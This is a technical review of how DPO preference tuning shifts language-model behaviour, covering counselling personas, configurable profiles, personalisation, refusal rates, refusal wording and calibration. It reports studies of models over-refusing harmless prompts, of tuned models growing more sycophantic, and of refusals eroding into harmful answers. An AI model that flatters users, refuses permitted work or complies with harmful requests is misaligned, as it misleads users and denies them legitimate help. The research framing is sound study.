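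Training against capitulation had no measurable effect on Qwen3 because the model rarely capitulated to begin with. It capitulated in 8.5% of its own sampled replies and confronted the client in 35%. How far this training can shift a model therefore depends on the mistakes the model already makes. The effect also varies between models in ways that are harder to predict. Training against confrontation lowered persistence to 39% on Qwen2.5-7B and 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. Attunement rose to 55% on Llama but stayed at 51% on Qwen2.5, even though Qwen2.5 was the most confrontational of the three and seemed to have the most room to improve.

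A system prompt did better than any mix. Untuned Qwen3 won 81.0% of the attunement comparisons when one added sentence told it to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. Persistence was 44.7%, which is not reliably below 50%. Chen and colleagues infer that the loss of persistence comes from optimising against confrontation, since attunement can rise without that loss. But some of the loss may instead come from the chosen answers. When they trained Qwen3 only to imitate those answers, persistence fell to 35.2%, lower than with any of the mixes, and attunement barely changed.

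The persistence scores are also the weaker half of the evidence. Three people with counselling training agreed poorly with one another when they scored persistence reply by reply. Their majority verdict did better, agreeing with the judge on direction in 76% of decided comparisons on persistence and 71% on attunement. A reply that looks like giving in may also be a sensible concession in a longer session, which a test of single replies cannot detect.

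### Beta and the learning rate

Lowering beta can strengthen a profile, but the effect is uneven. Chen and colleagues tried three values on Qwen3 while training only against confrontation. With the same random seed, betas of 0.5 and 0.3 gave identical scores of 38.0% for persistence and 60.6% for attunement. (The paper's main text compares the 0.3 run with the three-run average at 0.5, which makes it look as if there were a small difference between the two settings.) At 0.05, persistence fell to 26.1% and attunement rose to 72.9%, so the change began somewhere below 0.3. The lower setting strengthened the profile but didn't improve the trade-off, since attunement gained about twelve points and persistence lost about twelve.

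The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can cancel out the effect of beta. A pilot run used a beta of 0.1, which should have allowed more movement than 0.5, but changed neither score. Chen and colleagues thought the updates were too small, so they doubled the learning rate and made three passes through the data instead of one. But the pilot's rejected answers were also scripted failures that the model would hardly ever have produced. After training on them, the model ranked the pairs correctly nearly 80% of the time, but its replies stayed the same. The later runs added the model's own failed replies, so nobody can tell from this study how much the learning rate contributed.

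### Blending a tuned model with its reference

A developer has to choose beta before training. Blending offers a similar adjustment afterwards. Section 2's ideal tuned model, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose an operator mixes the log-probabilities of the two models, giving the tuned one a weight of $t$ and the reference one a weight of $1-t$:

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-t}\,\pi^*(y \mid x)^{t} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

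The result is the ideal model for a beta of $\beta/t$. In the earlier refusal example, a beta of 0.25 raised the refusal rate from 10% to 86%. Without retraining, a half-strength blend would lower that to 45%, and a quarter-strength blend to 23%.

Those figures hold only for the ideal model and for whole answers. A working system would approximate this by blending one token at a time, and it would have to run both models for every token. Blending the weights takes less computation, because the operator multiplies the adapter's contribution by $t$ and runs a single model. But a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so there is no formula for the refusal rate at half strength, and the operator has to measure each setting before offering it.

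Blending with the reference also scales the whole profile, so if warmth and flattery came from the same pairs, turning the profile down weakens both. Blending models trained for different aims is more flexible. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpolating the weights of such models produced a range of compromises between the aims. They did not try this on their counsellors, so it is unknown whether a blend could have kept more persistence than their mixes did.

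### One model that follows a stated profile

In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) trained a single model to change its behaviour according to a description in the system prompt. The method, CPT, starts from a rubric, a written scale for some quality of an answer. A stronger "teacher" model receives a task, the rubric and a target score, writes an answer meant to earn that score, and then repeats this for a different target. The teacher also summarises each combination of rubric and target in a system prompt of two or three sentences.

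One of the paper's examples is a film review with a rubric that rewards unconventional writing. The teacher writes a fragmented, absurd review when aiming for an extremely high score and an ordinary one when aiming for a low score. Both reviews go into the training data twice. The absurd review is the chosen answer and the ordinary one is rejected when the system prompt asks for fragmented and illogical text. The labels are swapped when the prompt asks for clear, conventional prose.

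The swap forces the model to use the system prompt. Let $g$ be beta times the growth in the log-probability gap between the absurd review and the ordinary one. If the model ignored the system prompt, $g$ would be the same in both entries, and their combined loss would be

$$-\log \sigma(g) - \log \sigma(-g)$$

This is smallest when $g$ is zero, its value at the start of training. The model can reduce the loss only by widening the gap in opposite directions under the two prompts.

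This arrangement should also prevent some of the side effects found in Olmo 3, where one model wrote all the preferred answers in the data that Blank and colleagues tested. In CPT every answer is preferred once and rejected once, so training doesn't favor or discourage a phrase overall just because it appears in only one of the two answers. The model can still learn to associate the phrase with one of the prompts. If the teacher's conventional answers happen to contain fewer hedges, the prompt for conventional prose will also reduce hedging.

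Gallego used four rubrics and three target levels (low, moderate and extremely high) to make 900 preference pairs, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini as teachers. A separate judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed that the teachers could hit their targets. Their average scores were 14.1 and 23.1 out of 100 for the low target, and 96.3 and 97.9 for the extremely high target. Gallego then trained five smaller models on the pairs with one pass of DPO, using LoRA adapters.

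In the main test, the same judge scored each model's writing against the rubric. An answer counted as correct if its score fell in the band the system prompt asked for: up to 40 for low, above 92.5 for extremely high, and anything in between for moderate.

| Model | Correct band before tuning | Correct band after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 60% | 83% |
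| Mistral-Small-24B | 52% | 78% |
| Phi-4-14B | 68% | 77% |

The untuned models received the same system prompts, so the middle column shows the effect of prompting alone. Training added between 9 and 26 points, but what it improved differed by model. For Phi-4, the rank correlation between the level requested and the score received was 0.92 before tuning and 0.93 after. Its answers were already in the right order, and tuning mostly moved their scores into the right bands. For Mistral-Nemo, the correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.93, so it became much better at distinguishing between the levels.

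All of this concerns style in creative writing. Gallego mentions safety level as a possible rubric but did not test refusals. A model that can adjust how absurdly it writes on request may not be as reliable at adjusting how often it refuses.

The tests also used only the system prompts written for the training data. The training pairs never covered a missing system prompt. Without one, the model might behave like its reference model or lean towards one of the profiles, and the loss doesn't determine which. The same problem arises when a prompt uses unfamiliar words or asks for two profiles at once. This hardly matters for prose style, but if the switch controlled refusals, an application that dropped its system prompt through a bug would be running a profile nobody had measured. Developers could add training pairs that have no system prompt and always favour a default behaviour, then test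 the model with paraphrased, contradictory and missing prompts. They would also have to decide who may write the system prompt, since that person controls the switch.

### Tuning to individual users

A user's identity can serve as the switch too. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with real people, which is unusual in a field that mostly relies on language models playing the part of users. Their starting point was PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back and held blind conversations with four versions of a chatbot:

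- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together
- the same model after a personalised form of DPO
- an untuned Llama model, in some cases a larger one, with a description of the user in its system prompt

In the personalised version, each user has ten learned vectors that the system places in front of the prompt, like extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model's weights. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, to reduce the amount of data needed.

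Participants chose the personalised model's opening reply as their favourite in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, the original model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from preference tuning in general, with tuning to the individual adding about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalise a little, because people ask different things and the model can learn what those who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

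The tuned models also wrote longer opening replies than the original, at 355 characters against 306, even though the PRISM answers came from models told to stay below 50 words to keep length out of the comparison. An automatic grader scored the tuned models higher than the untuned versions on sycophancy, by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, and on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), by 0.63. They were slightly less likely to commit to a clear position. With length held constant, people's ratings were about 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, so a service that tunes to its users' ratings would keep reinforcing it.

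Prompting came last in *PRISM-X* but did best in the counselling study, possibly because the prompts differed. The counselling prompt named the desired behaviour, whereas the *PRISM-X* prompts described a person and left the model to infer what that person would like. The prompted models in *PRISM-X* also wrote the shortest replies, and much of their disadvantage disappeared once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

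Unlike CPT, *PRISM-X* has a default for users it doesn't recognise. It falls back on a generic set of vectors, which replace the user's own in part of the training loss. All 530 participants were known users, so the experiment did not test this fallback.

### What hosted services let customers set

Customers who run DPO on someone else's platform get only some of these controls. OpenAI's guide lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions as the models for DPO. Customers upload text pairs, each with a single-turn conversation, and can set beta from 0 to 2 or leave it on automatic. OpenAI is closing the service, and on 14 January 2027 it will also shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every customer's tuned version of them. A company that relies on one of those tuned versions for its house style will have to rebuild the style on another model and test it again.

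Google lets customers adjust more settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* offers the number of passes, the adapter size, beta and a multiplier on the learning rate, and advises customers to leave them all unchanged for a first job. It recommends a beta between 0.01 and 0.5 and warns that at 0 the model stops learning. This happens because beta multiplies the whole DPO gradient, even though lower nonzero values allow the model to change more. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists five adapter sizes, from 1 to 16, and strongly recommends SFT on the chosen answers before preference tuning. OpenAI's guide recommends the same order.

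According to Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models*, each pair can include a system instruction. A customer could therefore build a CPT-style switch by uploading every pair twice, with different system instructions and opposite labels, although Google does not present the feature that way.

It is less clear which Gemini models support preference tuning. A forum post, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, announced support for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Google's current sample code starts a preference-tuning job on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but this is weak evidence of support. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised tuning for Gemini 3 models in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November, but neither notice mentions preference tuning. Customers should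 check the list of supported models before collecting preference pairs.

Together AI also offers DPO, which it describes on its *preference fine tuning* page as most effective for refining a model that already works. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Foundry platform and plans to keep tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027. Its notice is about fine-tuning in general, so customers who want DPO on those models would need to confirm that the extension covers it.

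The checks that come with these services are narrow. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. None of the categories covers refusals of harmless requests, misplaced confidence or sycophancy. Google Cloud automatically reports the preference loss on the training pairs and, if the customer supplies them, on validation pairs. That loss can fall while the chosen answers become less likely, so it could improve throughout a run that weakens the model's refusals.

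## What preference tuning does to refusals

To learn how a profile has changed refusals, a developer has to count them before and after tuning, on both harmless and harmful prompts. Researchers who did this found that one DPO recipe made some models refuse less and others refuse more. In another experiment, training a small model on preference pairs meant to make it more helpful cut its refusals of harmful prompts by about a third.

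### Reading B and H together

An operating point gives both rates, written as B/H, because a model can have a perfect B or a perfect H and still be unfit for use. The model in section 1 that refused 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones is at 5/90.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, compare operating points by whether one dominates another. A point dominates another if its B is no higher, its H is no lower, and at least one of them is better. For example, 5/90 dominates 8/88, but neither 5/90 nor 12/96 dominates the other, because 12/96 has a worse B and a better H. The tested frontier consists of the points that no other tested point dominates. To choose among them, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake.

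The tradeoff between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones depends heavily on who uses the model. Tuning might take a model from refusing 5% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones to refusing 12% and 96%. If 100 in every 100,000 prompts are harmful, the model would then refuse six more harmful prompts and about 7,000 more harmless ones. If half are harmful, it would refuse 3,000 more harmful prompts and 3,500 more harmless ones, which a cautious operator might accept.

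### The starting points in the Arabic study

Zbib and colleagues did 130 SFT and DPO training runs on five models that can handle Arabic: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, Fanar-1-9B and ALLaM-7B. They tested the models on the human-written part of AraSafe, a set of 12,077 prompts mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Of these, 10,823 are harmless and 1,254 harmful. An automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, classified each response as a refusal or not.

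The researchers first ran SFT on refusals alone, to test the effect of training data with nothing to discourage refusal. All five models moved towards refusing everything. After 10 training steps of 32 examples each, Llama refused all the harmless prompts, ALLaM 99.9% of them and Fanar 96.0%. Both Qwen models were refusing more than 80% by step 30. H rose to nearly 100% in every model, so a developer who tracked only H would have seen improvement and missed the refusals of harmless prompts.

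Stopping earlier would have rescued some of these runs. At step 10, Qwen 7B was at 18.4/92.0, close to the point the researchers later chose for it after much more careful training. But the window for stopping was narrow, as Llama's B rose from 26.5% at step 5 to 100% at step 10.

Mixing in helpful answers to harmless prompts made the training easier to control. The researchers tried mixes with between 5% and 30% refusals and set an illustrative target of an H of at least 90%. For each model, they chose the run with the lowest B among those that met the target. The chosen mix had 5% refusals for four of the models and 20% for Fanar. When they repeated the chosen runs with two more random seeds, four models met the target every time and Fanar met it in two runs out of three. Raising the target from 90% to 95% added between 7.8 and 23.4 points of B, depending on the model, and none of Fanar's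 runs on mixed data reached 95%.

### One DPO recipe, opposite moves

The DPO stage came after SFT and used 20,000 preference pairs with a beta of 0.1. Half of the pairs had harmful prompts, with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The other half had harmless prompts, in two versions. In V1, both answers were helpful and one was better. In V2, the chosen answer was helpful and the rejected one was a refusal, which should directly teach a model to stop refusing harmless prompts.

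| Model | Original B/H | After SFT | After DPO with V2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 8.3/69.9 | 18.6/92.4 | 13.7/89.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.1 | 22.6/92.8 | 17.9/86.1 |
| ALLaM | 19.4/86.2 | 16.5/92.3 | 16.3/88.1 |
| Llama | 10.6/79.6 | 22.0/92.8 | 31.3/96.2 |
| Fanar | 28.8/74.7 | 14.0/90.0 | Not measured |

DPO lowered both rates, B and H, in the Qwen models and raised both in Llama. In all three models, one rate improved and the other worsened compared with SFT, so whether DPO helped depends on which rate matters more to the developer. ALLaM came closest to a clear loss. Zbib and colleagues group it with the Qwen models, but its B fell by only 0.2 points, which is within sampling error, while its H fell by 4.2.

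The two Qwen results look similar, but the 7B result is better. An operator could also lower B by sending a random share of prompts to the original model. For Qwen 7B, sending half of them would give a B of about 13.5 and an H of about 81.2. DPO reached a similar B with an H eight points higher, so it made the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. For Qwen 3B, sending a third of the prompts to the original model would give a B of about 18.2 and an H of about 85.6, almost the same as DPO achieved.

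The V2 pairs had surprisingly little of their intended effect. When the training file interleaved harmful and harmless pairs, switching from V1 to V2 changed B by a point or less in the Qwen models and ALLaM, and raised it by three points in Llama. Other file orders gave no consistent benefit across the models. In ALLaM, B fell by 1.4 points with the harmless pairs first and rose by 3.1 with the harmful pairs first. The only large drop was in Llama with the harmful pairs first, where the V1 run had failed. One possible reason for the small effect is that the harmless prompts were general ones that the models may already have answered before training, which would leave few refusals to correct.

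Qwen 7B with V1 pairs reached 14.8/90.5. This meets the 90% target with a lower B than the SFT run the researchers selected. Their table of the lowest B at each target still lists the SFT run, apparently because it compares only SFT runs. Under V1, Fanar moved in the same direction as Llama, to 30.1/97.2. The researchers could not run a comparable V2 test on Fanar, so they estimated its position from the other models and left the estimate out of their conclusions.

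The failed V1 run of Llama ended at 74.8/89.3, refusing three-quarters of harmless prompts. A run with the same pairs in a different file order ended at 29.5/94.9. The training software reshuffled the data anyway, so file order may not be the cause. Nobody has explained the failure, but it shows that rerunning a recipe may not give the same operating point.

No one has explained why Llama moved in the opposite direction from Qwen, either. The preference pairs can't be the whole reason, since all the models trained on the same ones. Adding a separate safety filter had equally unpredictable effects. After SFT, the filter lowered H in four of the five models but raised it in Fanar, whose B also rose by eight points.

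### How far to trust the automatic judge

Every rate in the Arabic study depends on Qwen3Guard's labels. To check them, two people labelled 300 responses without seeing its labels. They agreed on 89.0% of the responses and then settled their differences. Qwen3Guard matched the settled labels 88.7% of the time. Aya Expanse 32B, a judge model from another developer, matched them 91.0% of the time, a difference too small to be conclusive.

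The judge's accuracy was near 89%, but its errors did not cancel out. On a balanced part of the sample, the judge's labels gave 16.7/82.0 and the human labels gave 23.3/76.7. The judge's labels made the models look better on both rates by five to seven points, which is more than DPO moved Qwen 7B. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after tuning, the measured change can still be about right, but DPO also changes how a model words its answers, which could change the judge's mistakes.

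In the human-labelled sample, 44 responses to harmful prompts did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. A fall in H therefore means more harmful answers, but fewer than the number of refusals lost.

Zbib and colleagues note that they repeated only the selected SFT runs with new seeds, so each DPO result comes from a single seed. Their V2 results are somewhat reassuring, because three runs with differently ordered files gave nearly identical rates for each model. They also note that they tested more mixes on some models than on others, and that their records lack details such as the exact number of examples in each mix.

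The results may not carry over to other kinds of Arabic either, because the harmful training prompts were machine-translated into the formal written language. The researchers tested a separate set of 730 prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. SFT raised H in all five models, but none reached 90%, and Qwen 3B rose only from 22.9% to 34.8%. These rates are less certain because the judge's accuracy fell to 77.5% on Arabizi. A developer whose users write in several scripts needs an operating point for each script.

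### How helpfulness training erodes refusals

In the Arabic study, half of the pairs were about harmful prompts. Many profiles contain few such pairs or none, and they can still change H. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measure this as refusal erosion, the fall in H between the checkpoint before preference tuning and the one after it:

$$E = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

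The subtraction matters because two models can end with different values of H if one refused more to begin with or if tuning reduced its refusals less.

The researchers wanted to know whether two models that look the same before DPO respond to it in the same way. They made six branches from a partly trained OLMo-2 model with one billion parameters, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each branch on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: generic web pages, more strictly filtered web pages, writing about values and AI behaviour, safety material, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety material consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

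All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO. The DPO data were 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset, and beta was 0.1. After SFT, the branch that had finished on web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the branch that had finished on safety text refused 88.2%. They were also within about a point of each other on following instructions and on general ability. DPO then removed these amounts of refusal, averaged over three runs:

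| Harmful prompts | Refusal erosion, web text last | Refusal erosion, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

Both branches refused far less after DPO, even though nothing in the training aimed to reduce refusals. The eight-point gap between them is more surprising, because no test before DPO had predicted it. A developer who wanted the more cautious model might have picked the web branch, which refused slightly more at the SFT stage, and ended up with the less cautious one.

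Protection depended on both the kind of text and its position. Filtered web pages and mathematics gave no protection, while the educational text gave some. When the researchers gave one branch filtered web text and then safety text, DPO removed 34.8 points on the unsafe XSTest prompts. With the same two texts in the opposite order, it removed 50.7 points.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the effect was specific to one dataset or training method. Training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, eroded refusals by an average of 9.1 points in the web branch and 6.8 in the safety branch. That dataset was about a third as large, so training was shorter. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers eroded refusals by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. This arithmetic training uses no preference pairs, so likelihood displacement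 within pairs cannot be the only cause of lost refusals. More generally, a model may lose behaviour that later training never rewards.

Some of the refusals DPO removed were over-refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, the safety branch ended with a higher B than the web branch. The text it was trained on last preserved refusals in general and did not make it better at recognising harm. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Judged by B and H, neither branch was clearly better.

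### What a small model can show about large ones

The 32-point loss is weak evidence about commercial assistants. The branches were trained on roughly 1% of the text used in OLMo-2-1B's full pretraining. They scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance level on a test with four options per question. Two models at chance level will get about the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from a checkpoint near the end of the same model's pretraining, at about four trillion tokens. The gap in refusal erosion between the web and safety branches shrank from 9.1 points, as measured for this comparison, to about 0.5. They attribute this to the small relative amount of added text, 500 million tokens on top of four trillion. Using less safety text at the early checkpoint also shrank the gap, which supports their explanation.

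The later checkpoint also lost far fewer of its refusals. After DPO, its web branch refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts, 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts, an average of 85%. Even if the branch had refused every harmful prompt before DPO, its average would have fallen by only 15 points. The 32-point figure therefore does not apply even to a fully trained model of the same size.

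The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1B, which is from a different model family. DPO removed 25.3 points from its web branch and 10.5 from its safety branch, although the SFT starting points matched less well. Larger models can also have large losses. In the experiment described in section 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 41 points of H on its training prompts, but the training pairs were about harmful requests and the learning rate was high.

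A developer working with a larger model can reasonably infer from these experiments that matching SFT scores don't guarantee matching results after DPO, but the experiments don't show how many points a larger model would lose.

### Whose words the refusal uses

Developers who want a profile to preserve or strengthen refusals usually add pairs in which the chosen answer is a refusal. They then have to decide what that refusal should contain. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Bilibili made this choice for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters.

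The team compared chosen answers taken from a collection of human-written refusals with ones the model generated itself after a system prompt told it to refuse. When a user asks how to make a harmful computer virus, the human-written refusal contains an apology, a statement that the question cannot be answered for now and an invitation to ask another. In its own refusal, the model writes that it cannot give steps or guidance for creating a virus.

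Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones as training targets. They report that the human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave the wording a very low probability, and that training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. They say the self-generated refusals had neither side effect, but they give no refusal rates for either version, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was. The virus example suggests that the model's refusals are also more specific, because its refusal names the request while the human-written one would fit any question.

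Training on a model's own answers destroyed its refusals in section 2, but Bilibili's method probably avoids this because its rejected answers are different. In most of the section 2 pairs, both answers were refusals, whereas here a deliberate refusal is paired with whatever the model would normally have said. If the model would normally have refused, both answers are again refusals, and a developer would do well to remove the pair.

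### Stock phrases and stated reasons

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of how refusals are worded. Kim and Kim split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals.

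The tests included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. An answer counted as helpful only if it fully complied, without partial refusals or excessive caution. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Refusals in the training data | Helpful answers to harmless lookalikes (XSTest, OKTest) | Compliance with harmful prompts (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) |
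|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal sentence made the model far more useful on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it also led to a few more harmful answers. The increase was larger for Mistral-7B. With reasons that named the request, its compliance with harmful prompts rose from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is fair for Llama but slightly overstated for Mistral.

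Repetition seems to be a large part of the problem. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only refusal cut helpful answers on XSTest from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the single stock sentence with 15 different versions raised the rate from 39% to 55%. The model apparently learns to associate a few risky-looking words with a fixed opening, regardless of what the user wants.

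To test that connection, the researchers added stock sentences only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Adding them to examples with "shoot" lowered the share of helpful answers to harmless questions with that word from 88% to 72%. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the target, but also to 42% when the target was any of the other words.

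These experiments used SFT, and nobody has shown that DPO would produce the same numbers. The mechanism could well carry over, since models also pick up stock phrases easily under DPO. A developer building safety pairs could vary the opening sentences and explain in each refusal what is wrong with the specific request.

How a model words its refusals also affects how testers should count them. Lu and colleagues searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten phrases such as "I cannot". This worked for their models, where a trained classifier agreed with the search on at least 97% of answers. But when a user asked Kim and Kim's reasons-only model how to blow up a house, its answer began with a statement that this was highly illegal and dangerous. A phrase search could miss refusals like this one, so the model would seem to refuse far fewer harmful requests when only its wording had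 changed.

### Reducing over-refusal on purpose

Developers can also use preference tuning to reduce over-refusal. POROver, a method published in 2024, starts with a model that is safe but refuses too much, and uses preference optimisation with a stronger model's answers to make it more willing to help. Its developers reported far fewer needless refusals at a similar level of safety. In the Arabic study, Qwen 7B also improved, with B falling by almost five points and H by about three, but Llama's result shows that the remedy can backfire.

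One explanation for over-refusal comes from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They asked why a model still refuses harmless lookalikes when every training example has the right label. They found that harmful examples all push the weights in much the same direction, because their refusals are so alike, and these pushes add up. The combined push can then change how the model treats a lookalike prompt. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing that prompt minus the log-probability of answering it helpfully. One small training step on harmful examples changes $m$ by about

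$$\eta \,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harmful}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average gradient of the loss on the harmful examples, and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for refusing and answering the lookalike prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients resembled $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$, so the expression tends to be positive. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts then makes it more likely to refuse the lookalikes, even though none of them is labeled for refusal.

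GOAL removes the main refusal directions from the updates for lookalike prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. It also adds a term that keeps the model's internal representations of harmful and lookalike prompts apart. GOAL is a form of SFT, so its results don't show what DPO would do, but its comparison with ordinary SFT is useful for choosing preference data. The training set had only 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers.

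On OR-Bench-Hard, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 26.5% of the harmless prompts. Ordinary SFT on the 500 examples raised this to 66.0%, and GOAL raised it to 77.0%, so most of the improvement in compliance came from the data rather than the change in training method. The safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 96% throughout. On a second collection of safety tests, the score fell from 99.8% to 97.9% with ordinary SFT and to 98.6% with GOAL. For Gemma-7B, however, ordinary SFT lowered compliance from 62.3% to 58.1%, and only GOAL raised it, to 70.1%.

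Some of these gains could come from familiarity, because the 100 lookalike examples came from the same three collections as part of the test. But Llama-2-7B-Chat also improved on OKTest, which supplied no training data, rising from 76.0% to 92.3% with ordinary SFT and to 97.0% with GOAL. A developer building V2-style pairs could similarly find harmless prompts that the current model refuses and use those refusals as the rejected answers.

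## What preference tuning does to uncertainty

Besides harm-based refusals, preference tuning changes how sure a model sounds and how often it abstains. Much of this depends on the preference pairs, but the DPO loss itself also tends to push probabilities towards extremes.

### Three signs of confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signs of how sure a model is: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and its behaviour, such as hedging or abstaining. Each can change without the others. Asked when a village hall was built, a model might give "1926" a probability of 0.55, write that it is 90% sure, and not abstain. Training could raise the probability to 0.99 without changing the stated confidence, or remove the statement of confidence while the probability stays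 at 0.55.

Users see only the text, but software that decides when to look something up often uses the model's probabilities. A profile can therefore mislead one while seeming fine to the other.

Developers rarely publish figures for any of the three. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

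### Calibration error, with an example

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

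Suppose a model answers 100 questions before tuning. It claims 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and gets 80% of those right. It claims 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 60% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. After tuning, the model claims 95% confidence in all 100 answers and gets 72 right. All the answers now fall in one bin, so the ECE is that bin's gap, 0.23. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 72%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would call the tuning a success even though calibration got worse.

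ECE can also be misleading. If the tuned model gave every answer 72% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help users spot the 28 wrong answers. Testers therefore add AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.5, and it would also be 0.5 if every answer had 72% confidence. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and not on their size.

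The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. In the example it worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

### The argument about the missing term

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares DPO with SFT to give a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence from DPO. SFT makes the example answers as probable as possible. If 70% of the examples for some kind of question answer A and 30% answer B, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. As long as the examples are representative, the model's probabilities come to match real frequencies.

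The DPO loss has no such stopping point, because it depends only on the gap between two answers. It contains no term for whether either answer is true or how often answers of that kind are right.

In section 2's example, a beta of 0.1 turned a 73% preference among raters into a probability above 99.9%. The 73% was a share of raters' votes, which may differ from the chance that an answer is true.

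This argument shows that DPO doesn't directly reward good calibration, but calibration won't necessarily get worse, because the preference pairs can carry information about what is true.

### What happened when researchers tested it

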